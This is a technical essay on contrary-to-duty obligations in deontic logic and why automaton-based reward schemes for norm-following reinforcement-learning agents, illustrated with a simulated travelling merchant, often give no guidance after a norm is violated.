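# What a learning agent should do after breaking a norm: contrary-to-duty and reparational obligations in automaton-based enforcement

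## Duties that begin when another duty is broken

Some obligations apply only after another one has been broken. A driver who causes a crash must stop and help, and a supplier that delivers late must pay a contractual penalty. Philosophers and logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and since the 1960s they have argued about how to state them without contradiction. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers want such agents to respect legal, social and ethical norms while pursuing their tasks, but sometimes an agent cannot avoid breaking one.

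In 2022, *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, introduced a simulated merchant that later work on norm-following agents has reused several times. The merchant carries ore across a map to a market, and its norms forbid it to enter areas where there are bandits. On one stretch the only road runs through such an area, so the merchant goes in and the bandits attack. It can fight and keep the ore, or hand the ore over, which also ends the attack. The prohibition on entering cannot guide this choice, because the merchant has already broken it, but a further norm requires a merchant under attack in a dangerous area to hand over its goods.

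The prohibition on entering applies first, so it is the primary obligation. Breaking it triggers the duty to hand over the goods, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation (CTD). CTDs that require amends, such as compensation or an apology, are called reparational obligations. Others only limit how bad the violation is. The term "secondary obligation" covers all CTDs.

Logicians write a conditional obligation as O(p|q), which reads "p is obligatory when q is true". A prohibition F(p|q) is short for O(¬p|q), where ¬ means "not". A norm with no condition is written without the bar, so the merchant's primary obligation is F(at_danger). An agent violates O(p|q) at any moment when q is true and p is false. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) writes the general pattern as a primary obligation O(p|q) together with a secondary obligation O(r|¬p ∧ q), where ∧ means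 "and". The secondary obligation applies exactly when the agent violates the primary one.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives a household example. A robot ought to make sure that the medicine cabinet is full. If the cabinet is not full, the robot ought to make sure that an order goes out next. To get an instruction from this second rule, the robot must combine it with the fact that the cabinet is not full, which makes placing an order obligatory. Logicians call this step factual detachment, and it leads to problems.

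### Two puzzles for standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic (SDL), has one basic operator: Op means "it ought to be that p". On the usual interpretation, Op is true when p holds in every ideal world, meaning every world in which all is as it should be. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, give the principles that SDL adds to ordinary propositional logic:

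- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem.
- Distribution: O(p → q) implies (Op → Oq).
- No conflict: Op implies ¬O¬p, so p and its opposite cannot both be obligatory.

Necessitation and distribution together give a closure rule: if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a set of four sentences that SDL cannot represent properly. The version below is about a woman called Ann.

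1. Ann ought to help her neighbour.
2. If Ann helps, she ought to tell the neighbour she is coming.
3. If Ann does not help, she ought not to tell the neighbour she is coming.
4. Ann does not help.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the rest. With h for "Ann helps" and t for "Ann tells", they become Oh, O(h → t), ¬h → O¬t, and ¬h. Sentences 1 and 2 give Ot (Ann ought to tell) by distribution, and sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t (Ann ought not to tell) by simple detachment. The no-conflict principle rules out having both, so the set is inconsistent.

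Moving an O to remove the inconsistency makes one of the sentences redundant. If sentence 2 becomes h → Ot, it follows from sentence 4, because in classical logic a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1 by the closure rule, because h logically implies "if not h, then not t". Claßen and Delgrande state in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* that each encoding either produces an inconsistency or makes one sentence derivable from the others. Rewriting sentence 3 also creates a practical problem. SDL no longer derives that Ann ought to keep quiet, and it still derives Ot from sentences 1 and 2, which means that Ann ought to announce that she is coming even though she is not.

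Forrester's "gentle murder" case of 1984 has three premises: Smith ought not to murder Jones; if he does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently; and he does murder Jones. Let m be the murder and g a gentle murder. The second and third premises give Og, that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. A gentle murder is still a murder, so g logically implies m, and the closure rule then gives Om, that Smith ought to murder Jones. This contradicts the first premise. The intended conclusion is only that Smith, given what he is doing, ought to do it gently. Claßen and Delgrande offer a milder case with the same structure, in which a household robot ought not to touch an antique vase but, if it has to move the vase, ought to move it gently.

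The closure rule causes trouble in Ross's paradox, where a duty to mail a letter yields a duty to mail it or burn it. This sounds wrong because burning the letter would then fulfil a duty. But giving up closure would not resolve Chisholm's case, because the contradiction in its first encoding uses only distribution and the no-conflict principle. Logicians from Bengt Hansson in 1969 onwards instead took the conditional form O(p|q) as basic, and interpreted it by ordering worlds from better to worse rather than simply dividing them into ideal and non-ideal.

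### At least three ranks of outcome

An invented town where people dislike dogs and fences shows the reason for an ordering. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) describes the town, whose norms include a ban on dogs, a duty to have a fence if there is a dog, and a duty to have no fence if there is no dog. (The paper writes the condition before the duty, the reverse of the order in O(p|q).) SDL considers only ideal worlds, all of which have no dogs and no fences, so it cannot express that the owner of an illegal dog ought to put up a fence. Yet a fenced dog is better than a loose one and worse than no dog.

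That gives a strict chain of three outcomes, and two ranks cannot hold it.

| Outcome, best first | In the town | For the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | No dog and no fence | Stays out of dangerous areas |
| Primary obligation broken, secondary obligation met | A dog behind a fence | Enters, then hands over its goods |
| Both broken | A dog and no fence | Enters, then fights |

Three ranks are the minimum, but the town's norms produce four. Having a fence without a dog is also a violation, though a less serious one than keeping a dog.

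It is worth looking at what goes wrong when two neighbouring ranks merge, because a reward scheme for a learning agent can merge them by accident. If the bottom two become one, all violations count the same. A merchant that has entered the dangerous area then has no normative reason to prefer handing over the ore, and since fighting lets it keep the ore, it fights. If the top two become one, entering and paying up is as good as staying out. The merchant may then walk into danger whenever the route is profitable enough to cover the loss. An agent needs both gaps: one to keep it from breaking the primary obligation, and one to guide it afterwards. (These two mergers correspond to full and weak compliance, two standards that Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni define for whole sets of norms.)

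The need for both gaps also explains why a CTD is different from an exception. Hatschka and colleagues discuss three rules: a cottage ought to have no fence; if it has one, the fence ought to be white; and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside rule is an exception. It lifts the prohibition, so a fence by the sea breaks no rule and need not be white. The colour rule is a CTD and leaves the prohibition in place, so a white fence inland is better than a brown one but still should not be there. Rewriting the colour rule as "there may be a fence if it is white" would lose part of the original obligation.

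### What a secondary obligation can ask for

In the gentle murder, vase and white fence examples, the secondary obligation makes the violation less severe but does not compensate anyone for it. It governs how the agent performs the forbidden act, or some fact about the result, and the agent fulfils it while breaking the primary obligation.

Reparational obligations work differently, and they are the ones most people meet in ordinary life. Calegari and colleagues give the example of commercial contracts, which may require a party that delivers late or not at all to inform the other side, replace defective goods, compensate for damage or pay a penalty. They also cite civil liability, where someone who causes harm has to repair or mitigate it. Such duties usually fall due some time after the breach.

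Neufeld makes a related distinction between "compensatory" and "sub-ideal" contrary-to-duty obligations. In the compensatory case, meeting the secondary obligation makes up for the violation, so an agent may in theory break the primary obligation any number of times if it meets the secondary one each time. In the sub-ideal case, the agent should break the primary obligation only when it has no choice. The sub-ideal case is closely related to what Neufeld calls normative deadlock, a state in which every available action violates some norm.

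The distinction is useful, but it combines two questions that can have different answers: what the secondary obligation requires, and whether meeting it fully makes up for the violation. Many reparational obligations do not fully make up for it. A person who injures a neighbour and pays the hospital bill is still not allowed to do it again. Calegari and colleagues note that civil liability can include punitive damages for people who persist, which would make little sense if compensation settled everything. A designer who encodes a duty to compensate therefore has to decide separately whether the agent may break the norm as long as it compensates.

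The primary obligation often persists after the agent has broken it. The merchant that has passed through one dangerous area must still avoid the next, and a borrower who misses the due date still owes the loan as well as the late fee. The duties to avoid the next area and repay the loan are not secondary obligations, because the violation did not create them, but an agent can easily neglect them if its designer assumes the first violation ends the obligation.

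Duties also differ in when they bind. In Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, there are three temporal types, where β is the condition that triggers the duty, α is what the agent must bring about, and d is a deadline:

- A punctual obligation O(α|β) requires α at every moment when β is true. A car must stop while the light is red.
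- A maintenance obligation requires α to hold continuously from the trigger until d. A driver who has broken down on a motorway keeps the hazard lights on until the recovery truck arrives.
- An achievement obligation requires α to become true at least once before d. The merchant, having left home, must reach the market before sunset.

The terms have shifted, and Neufeld's 2023 dissertation uses "maintenance obligation" for the punctual type. Secondary obligations come in all three types. The merchant's duty to hand over its goods is punctual because it binds at the moment of the attack. A duty to pay compensation by a certain date is an achievement obligation.

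### The learning agent

Reinforcement learning represents the agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A labelled MDP adds true-or-false labels to the states, and norms are written using these labels. For example, the state in which the merchant stands on a dangerous square with some ore, one step from the market, while bandits attack has the labels at_danger, attack and has_ore.

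Labels on states alone would not capture every norm, because many norms concern the agent's actions rather than the states it reaches. Neufeld and colleagues therefore add the chosen action to the state's labels. In a 2025 restatement, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan attach labels directly to state-action pairs. Both methods allow a norm to refer to an action such as "unload".

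A policy assigns an action to each state, such as fighting when bandits attack. To compare policies, the agent adds up the rewards it expects from each, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 points is worth 90 if it arrives one step from now and about 35 if it arrives in ten.

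The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and then following its policy. In an example with invented numbers, fighting brings the merchant no immediate reward but lets it reach the market with its ore, which sells for 100 points. Unloading on the road loses 10 points and leaves the merchant with nothing to sell. The Q-value of fighting, with a discount factor of 0.9, is 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the Q-value of unloading is −10. With no norm yet in the calculation, the agent chooses the action with the higher value and fights.

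Agents seldom know these values in advance. In Q-learning, the method in most of the merchant experiments, the agent keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the agent reached, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate η controls the size of the correction. Suppose η is 0.5, the estimate for fighting starts at 0, and the agent already knows that selling at the market is worth 100. The estimate rises to 45 after one fight and 67.5 after two, then continues to approach 90. The agent also has to explore, usually by taking a random action some of the time, because it learns nothing about actions it never tries.

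An ordinary MDP reward depends only on the present state and action. It can therefore express "do not fight while under attack", but it can express "pay back what you owe" only if the state records the debt.

### Describing and tracking a history

Temporal logic gives a compact way to describe whole histories. The version in the restraining-bolt work is LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces, where a trace is a finite sequence of label sets, one for each step. Consider this three-step trace:

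- Step 0: at_home
- Step 1: at_danger, attack, unload
- Step 2: at_market

LTLf adds temporal operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The examples are all evaluated at step 0.

- Next: ○p means that p is true at the following step. ○at_danger is true.
- Until: p U q means that q becomes true at some step and that p is true at every step before it. ¬at_market U at_danger is true, since the merchant is away from the market until it reaches the danger.
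- Eventually: ◇p means that p is true now or at some later step. ◇at_market is true.
- Always: □p means that p is true at every step from now on. □¬at_danger is false.

With these operators, Neufeld and colleagues write the pattern of events that breaks each temporal type of obligation as a formula. A trace breaks a punctual obligation if it satisfies ◇(β ∧ ¬α), meaning that at some step the trigger β is present and the required α is missing. It breaks a maintenance obligation if it satisfies ◇(β ∧ (¬d U ¬α)), meaning that after the trigger, α fails before the deadline d has passed. It breaks an achievement obligation if it satisfies ◇(β ∧ (¬α U d)), meaning that the deadline arrives before α has happened. If the deadline never arrives within the trace, the agent has not violated the achievement obligation, so a duty to pay compensation "at some point" needs a due date before anyone can catch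 the agent breaking it.

On the three-step trace, ◇at_danger is true, so the merchant broke its primary obligation. The formula ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) is false, so it met the secondary one. By these two results, the history belongs in the middle rank of the table.

A computer can check such formulas with a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, including one starting state and some accepting states. The automaton reads the trace one label set at a time, and its current state and the labels it has just read determine its next state. It accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. For every LTLf formula, there is an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

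An automaton for ◇at_danger needs only two states. It starts in "clean" and stays there until it reads at_danger, then moves to "breached", the accepting state, and remains there. On the example trace it is in "clean" after step 0 and in "breached" after steps 1 and 2, so it accepts. The automaton for the opposite formula, □¬at_danger, is the same except that "clean" is the accepting state. This makes "breached" a rejecting sink, meaning a rejecting state that the automaton can never leave. The automaton's current state works as a small memory of the past, which an ordinary MDP lacks.

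### The Travelling Merchant

The merchant game takes place on a grid with the merchant's home on one side and the market on the other. Some squares hold trees, which yield wood, and others hold rocks, which yield ore. The merchant earns points for gathering resources and more for delivering them to the market. In the 2024 version, it loses points for unloading anywhere else. It is not allowed to return directly to the square it just left.

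When the merchant enters a dangerous area, bandits attack, and it can fight, unload its whole inventory for them, or try to escape. Fighting and unloading both end the attack. Escape is designed to be risky, and in the published experiments the researchers set its probability of failure to 1, so the attack always continues. This also makes the game deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same result. Without any norms, the merchant learns to take the route with the most resources and fight its way through the dangerous areas. In the 2024 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues trained this unconstrained agent for 3,000 episodes (complete runs of the game), long after its performance had levelled off.

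The "pacifist" norms forbid the merchant from being in danger, F(at_danger), and require it to unload its goods if it is attacked while in danger, O(unload | at_danger ∧ attack). In a slightly different 2022 version, the secondary obligation was to negotiate whenever in danger, and a separate rule counted unloading during an attack as negotiating. Both norms work against the merchant's interests, because the dangerous route is richer and unloading forfeits the cargo, so an agent that obeys them is unlikely to be doing so by coincidence.

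When Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant only the prohibition, it avoided the dangerous areas by circling near its home square until the episode timed out. Their experiments on contrary-to-duty obligations, and those in the 2024 work, used a setting that compels the merchant to keep moving toward the market. This forces it through the first dangerous area, but it can avoid the second by giving up some resources.

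The secondary obligation can be read in both of Neufeld's senses. On the compensatory reading, the merchant may enter danger freely as long as it then negotiates. This reading has little support in the story, because the goods go to the bandits, who are not really the victims of the merchant's trespass. The sub-ideal reading fits better, because unloading avoids a fight and so keeps a bad situation from getting worse. The merchant also discharges this duty on the spot, which makes the game an easier test than one with a duty that stays outstanding.

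On the sub-ideal reading, the desired behaviour in Neufeld's 2023 version is for the merchant to collect ore in the north-west corner of the map, give it up in the first dangerous area, and then continue east, gathering wood on the way to the market. When it can then choose between a safe path and a richer one through a second dangerous area, it should take the safe path, as it would have if it had not already broken a norm.

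## How an automaton steers a learner, and why guidance stops at a violation

A learning agent responds only to rewards, so a designer who wants the merchant to stay out of danger has to express the prohibition F(at_danger) as rewards. The usual method attaches an automaton to the agent's environment so that rewards can depend on the past. This can keep an agent from breaking a norm, but in many published versions the automaton stops influencing the agent's choices after a violation.

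### From a norm to a policy

The method has five steps:

1. Write the norm as a temporal-logic formula that is true of exactly the histories that comply with it. Neufeld and colleagues call this a compliance specification. For F(at_danger) it is □¬at_danger.
2. Translate the formula into an automaton. For □¬at_danger this is the earlier two-state automaton, which moves from the accepting state "clean" to the rejecting sink "breached" when it first reads at_danger.
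3. Combine the automaton with the labelled MDP. A state of the combined system, the extended MDP, is a pair (q, s), where q is the automaton's current state and s is the agent's situation in the world.
4. Pay the agent a bonus r at every step that leaves the automaton in an accepting state, on top of the task reward.
5. Run ordinary reinforcement learning, such as Q-learning, on the extended MDP. The resulting policy can choose different actions on the same square, depending on q.

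With several norms, each has its own automaton, and a state becomes a tuple (q₁, …, qₙ, s). An action leads from s to s′ with the same probability as before, and every automaton moves according to its own arrows. In the version that Neufeld and colleagues use, the reward is

R′(q₁, …, qₙ, s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ rᵢ

where the sum runs over the automata whose next state is accepting. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi proved in 2018 that this kind of construction is faithful: an optimal policy for the extended MDP is also optimal for the original problem, in which rewards depend on the whole history.

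For the merchant's single prohibition, the extended MDP is in effect two copies of the map, one clean and one breached, with a one-way passage from the first to the second at every dangerous square. The table shows the merchant's path through it. Dealing with the bandits and moving on count as one step to keep the trace short.

| Step | Labels and action | Automaton | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at_home, has_ore, east | clean → clean | r |
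| 1 | at_danger, attack, has_ore, unload | clean → breached | 0 |
| 2 | east | breached → breached | 0 |
| 3 | at_danger, attack, fight | breached → breached | 0 |
| 4 | at_market | breached → breached | 0 |

The last two columns stay the same if the merchant fights at step 1 instead of unloading, or if it avoids the second dangerous area at step 3.

### Values beyond the rejecting sink

What the agent learns from this depends on what it maximises. The standard approach in safe reinforcement learning, as Neufeld and colleagues describe it, is to look for a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. In the breached copy of the map, that probability is zero because every action leads to another breached state and no breached state is accepting. Fighting, unloading and trying to escape therefore all have a value of zero, and the agent's choice depends only on how the program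 breaks ties, for example by taking the first action on its list.

The tie can start before the violation, because the probability of compliance is zero in any state from which every route leads through danger. When the game forces the merchant to keep moving toward the market, its home square is such a state. The formula then gives no guidance at any point in the game, and a route through one dangerous area scores the same as a route through two.

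Most agents also have a task, and the task reward R(s, a) in the formula above remains after a violation ends the bonus. Until then, the bonus deters violations. Suppose r is 20, the discount factor is 0.9, and the merchant is about to enter a dangerous square with ten steps left in the episode. Obeying the norm for those ten steps is worth 20 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹), or about 130 points. If a safe route is just as long, the merchant will pass up any loot worth less than that.

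On the dangerous square, the bonus is zero whatever the merchant does next. With the numbers from the earlier Q-learning example, fighting is worth 90 points and unloading is worth −10, so fighting is better by 100 points regardless of r. If a designer raises r to 1,000, the merchant tries much harder to avoid danger, but it still fights and keeps its ore when it has to enter a dangerous square.

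### Ending the episode at the violation

The reward formula is based on the restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) defines a bolt as a set of LTLf formulas, each paired with a reward that the agent receives when the formula is satisfied. The bolt and the agent can have different sensors. In one example, a robot at a party must serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. The robot relies on the bolt to identify guests and remember what each has received, but the bolt gives it only the extra rewards and the current states of the automata. From these, the robot can learn to act differently at different stages.

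De Giacomo and colleagues tested bolts in three simulations: the video game Breakout, where the agent had to clear columns of bricks from left to right; an educational game in which a robot visits coloured cells in a set order; and the party. Training took between three minutes and an hour, and they chose the time limits so that the agent always found a policy consistent with the specification. They restarted the episode when the automaton reached a satisfied state or a failure state from which no formula could still come true, or when the agent hit a limit on the number of actions.

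Restarting at a failure is sensible if the aim is to learn compliant behaviour quickly, since the agent spends no time on attempts that have already failed. But the agent then never takes a training step after a failure. If a robot trained this way hands a child a glass of wine, it has no experience of taking it back. Its Q-values for the states that follow a failure are still the initial values the programmer set. The experiments could not reveal this because the agents were evaluated by how far they satisfied the specification.

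Reward machines are a closely related tool. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a finite-state machine that reads the events the agent causes and outputs the reward function that applies in each state. The paper's running example is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the robot picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 on delivery. If the robot breaks a decoration, the machine moves to a terminal state, which ends the episode with no reward.

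The definition does not require this. Toro Icarte and colleagues allow a machine with no terminal states, for tasks that never end, and rewards can differ from one machine state to the next. A designer could therefore add a state for "decoration broken", in which the robot earns half a point (an invented figure) if it sweeps up the pieces and then delivers the coffee, and nothing if it delivers without sweeping. That gives the three ranks of outcome that a secondary obligation needs. The new risk is that breaking a decoration can become the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, this happens when the route that breaks one saves at least seven steps, counting the time spent sweeping, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, which is less than the half point the robot still earns.

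In several recent papers, a failure state with no exit has become part of the standard equipment:

- *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) includes a rejecting state in its definition of a reward machine and explains that this state "indicates unrecoverable failure".
- *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses a more expressive language that can store variables, but an observation that makes the monitor's verdict false still leads to a terminal failure state.
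- *RM-VLM* (2026) has a language model write reward machines from task descriptions. Its prompt tells the model to encode any constraint that must hold throughout the task, such as "never pick up X", as transitions to the rejecting state.

The prompt in *RM-VLM* also has some machines return to the initial state and award another point after each completed round. The design therefore allows for an agent that succeeds repeatedly, but has no similar provision for one that continues after a failure.

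Continuing the episode after a violation gives the agent no guidance if every continuation gets the same reward. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), a monitor that detects a violation of a safety formula fixes the reward at a constant ζ, which is zero or negative, for the rest of the trace, replacing the task reward as well. When ζ is zero, a car that has run a red light gets no further reward, whether or not it then brakes for pedestrians. When ζ is negative, longer episodes are penalized more. At −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, two more steps lower the return by 1.9 and ten more lower it by about 6.5, so an agent that can end the episode will learn to end it quickly, by whatever means it has.

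*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* uses the constant because an agent should not be able to recover a positive return after an unsafe act. This is a fair concern, since an agent that can recover may learn to accept the violation in exchange for later reward. But addressing it only requires every history with a violation to score below the compliant ones, so histories with a violation can still have different scores.

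### Shields when no safe action is left

A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that uses a model of the environment to compute the risk of every state-action pair. The tool then gives the agent a mask that marks each action as allowed or forbidden. In one of the test environments, the agent crosses slippery ground near lava. Falling into the lava ends the episode, so a shield designed for that case doesn't need to specify what the agent should do next.

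An agent often has to keep acting even when it can't comply with a norm. If a shield enforces □¬at_danger and the only road runs through a dangerous area, every action is equally unsafe. A strict mask would forbid all of them, so the software would need another rule to choose one.

One option is to hand control to a backup policy. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once, one for the task and one for safety. Its automaton accepts a trace once it violates the safety property, and the corresponding states of the extended MDP are labelled "unsafe". Before each step, the shield estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below a threshold, the action goes ahead; otherwise the backup policy acts. The thresholds for the steps add up to the total risk the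 designer will accept, so a budget of 5% over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step. The guarantee assumes the agent starts in states where the backup policy can keep the total risk within the budget.

After a violation, this probability is 1 for every action, so the shield always uses the backup policy. That policy has no basis for choosing between actions either, because its training penalizes all violating traces equally. In this line of work, "recovery" means returning to safety when a violation is close but has not yet happened. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) similarly calls a state recoverable if a backup controller can, with high probability, return the system to a region where it can stay safe. A trajectory from an irrecoverable state goes on to break the constraint.

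*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) covers the case where no action is admissible. The robot works through a fixed list until something succeeds: brake to a safe stop, reverse to the last state that had an admissible action, search again for a plan with looser settings, and ask a human to take over. The paper also requires designers to report how often the robot falls back on this list. The list is useful for a robot arm or a vehicle, but it is the same whichever constraint is involved. For the merchant, stopping means staying under attack, the game forbids going back the way it came, and nothing on the list corresponds to handing over the goods.

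An older design comes closer to treating mistakes as a normal part of operation. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) built shields for hardware such as a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never both be green, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a phase before green switches from one road to the other.

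Suppose the farm road has the green light and the controller, through a bug, outputs green for both roads. The shield immediately replaces this output with a permitted one. It then needs a state from which to resume monitoring, since an automaton for the three rules would now be in its error state. Bloem and colleagues assume that the intended output was a permitted one, either "both red" or "farm road green". The shield tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. If the controller next gives green to the highway, the intended output must have been "both red".

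They call such a shield k-stabilizing, because it may depart from the controller's output for at most k steps in a row after an error. A second error within that window puts the shield into a permanent fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's. In a variant, the second error restarts the count. For the traffic light, their tool found a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second.

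This is a precedent for agents that must continue after breaking a norm. The monitor returns from the error to ordinary states and can detect the next one, an idea also behind the automaton resets in later work on norms. Here, however, only the controller makes the mistake. The shield corrects it before it reaches the road, and Bloem and colleagues require the combined system to satisfy the rules at all times. They compute a "winning region" of states from which the rules remain enforceable whatever inputs arrive. A correction made outside this region comes too late. A merchant compelled to walk through danger starts outside it, so no value of k would produce a shield for that merchant.

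### Where the loss comes from

It would be easy to conclude that automata cannot represent what happens after a violation. They can. The following automaton for the merchant has three states:

- "Clean": the merchant has not been in danger.
- "Entered": it has been in danger, and has unloaded whenever bandits attacked it there.
- "Both broken": at some point it was under attack in danger and did not unload. This state is a sink.

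The automaton records enough to distinguish fighting from unloading, but whether the merchant learns the difference depends on how the designer uses the automaton's three states. The table gives the value of each action on the dangerous road under four schemes, with the same task rewards as before.

| What the agent maximises | Fight | Unload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of remaining in "clean" | 0 | 0 | Tie |
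| Task reward, plus 20 for each step in "clean" | 90 | −10 | Fights |
| Probability of never reaching "both broken" | 0 | 1 | Unloads |
| Task reward, minus 150 for moving to "both broken" | −60 | −10 | Unloads |

The first two schemes fail because they distinguish only "clean" from everything else. If "clean" is the only accepting state, the other two states are interchangeable for acceptance. A standard procedure for simplifying automata merges them, which gives back the two-state automaton for □¬at_danger. De Giacomo and colleagues use such minimal automata, so their construction would not keep a state like "entered". The distinction is lost because the formula is false of both histories.

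With the third scheme's formula, □¬(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), the merchant unloads. But the formula treats "clean" and "entered" the same, so the merchant has no normative reason to stay out of danger. Neufeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, full and weak compliance each leave one of the two norms unenforced in this way.

The fourth scheme rewards something other than the truth of a single formula. Any penalty above 100 points makes unloading the better choice, because fighting otherwise earns 100 points more. A complete scheme would also need a separate penalty for entering.

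Before the restraining bolt appeared, research on process monitoring already had formulas that specify what must happen after a violation. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) gives the example of a customer who breaks a constraint by cancelling an order after closing it and must then pay a supplement. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) develops this into a general pattern with a default constraint and a compensating one. In the simplest version, a payment made before the violation counts as compensation, so the paper adds a "reactive" version in which the compensating behaviour must come afterwards. When the violation occurs, the verdict of the automaton for such a formula still depends on what happens next. These monitors only evaluate processes, but a designer could attach rewards to the same automata to train an agent.

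A different approach is to give formulas more than two truth values. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) does this so that small violations count for less than large ones. As *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) explains, "always p" then has five grades: p holds throughout, or it fails only finitely often, infinitely often, almost always, or always. An agent graded this way can still get a worse grade after its first violation. However, the grades apply to infinite histories and measure how persistently p fails. A merchant that enters danger once gets the same grade, "finitely often", as one that enters fifty times, and the grade for "never at_danger" is the same whether the merchant fought or unloaded.

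Recent work has begun to guide learning agents after a violation. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) trains neural networks to play Pac-Man under norms, using a separate penalty for each norm and automata that leave the sink after a violation. One norm forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts. A second, higher-priority norm requires it to eat one early in the game, so it cannot satisfy both. A contrary-to-duty obligation requires it to stop for a turn after eating a ghost.

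Neufeld and colleagues averaged their results over 20 separately trained policies, each playing 10,000 games. With the PPO training algorithm, agents under no norms ate 3.64 ghosts per game and failed to stop 3.39 times, or after about 93% of the ghosts they ate. Agents trained under all three norms ate 1.10 ghosts per game and failed to stop 0.0032 times, or after about 0.3% of the ghosts they ate. The automata and penalties therefore still had an effect after the violation. But this duty is easy to meet, because it falls due at once and the game deducts only one point for each step that passes.

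## Why one formula for all the norms loses the secondary duty

The Pac-Man agents had a separate penalty for each norm. Neufeld and colleagues proved in a 2022 paper that if a designer instead combines all the norms into a single temporal-logic formula, either the primary or the secondary obligation is lost under fairly mild conditions.

### Full and weak compliance

A formula is either true or false of a trace, so the designer has to decide which traces count as compliant. A trace complies with a single obligation if no step violates it. For a set of norms, Neufeld and colleagues define two standards:

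- A trace is fully compliant if it complies with every obligation in the set.
- A trace is weakly compliant if, for every obligation O(p|q) that it violates, the set contains another obligation O(r|s), where s is true exactly when ¬p ∧ q is true, and the trace complies with O(r|s).

Every fully compliant trace is also weakly compliant, because it has no violations to make up for. The 2022 version of the merchant's norms fits these definitions exactly, because the duty to negotiate applies whenever the merchant breaks the prohibition on being in danger. A merchant that stays out of danger complies fully. One that enters danger but negotiates every time complies only weakly, and one that fights even once complies in neither sense.

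### Full compliance makes the secondary obligation redundant

Neufeld and colleagues show that when a set of norms contains a primary obligation O(p|q) and its secondary obligation O(r|¬p ∧ q), deleting the secondary obligation does not change the meaning of the full-compliance formula. The proof has to show that the original set and the smaller set accept the same traces.

1. Suppose a trace fully complies with the original set. It violates none of those obligations, so it violates none in the smaller set.
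2. Suppose a trace fully complies with the smaller set, which still contains the primary obligation. Then the trace has no step at which q is true and p is false. The secondary obligation applies only at such steps, so it never applies and the trace cannot violate it. The trace therefore complies with the original set too.

If these are the only two norms, the full-compliance formula is □(q → p) ∧ □((¬p ∧ q) → r). The left half guarantees that the "if" part of the right half is always false, so the whole formula is equivalent to □(q → p), which does not contain r.

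### Weak compliance makes the primary obligation redundant

Under weak compliance, the designer can delete the primary obligation instead. This proof also has two directions.

1. Suppose a trace weakly complies with the original set. If deleting the primary obligation does not affect when the other norms apply, every remaining violation still has the fulfilled secondary obligation it had before. The trace therefore weakly complies with the smaller set.
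2. Suppose a trace weakly complies with the smaller set. If it never violates the primary obligation, putting that obligation back changes nothing. If it does violate it, the secondary obligation has to make up for this. That obligation is in the smaller set and has no secondary obligation of its own, so a weakly compliant trace cannot have violated it. The trace therefore weakly complies with the original set.

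For the two norms alone, the weak-compliance formula is □((¬p ∧ q) → r). The primary obligation's content appears only in the condition that makes r due.

This proof needs more conditions than the one for full compliance. It also requires that no other norm depend on the primary obligation being in force. In an invented example, any merchant with a duty to avoid danger must also carry a map. Deleting the prohibition on danger would also cancel the duty to carry a map, so traces without a map would become acceptable.

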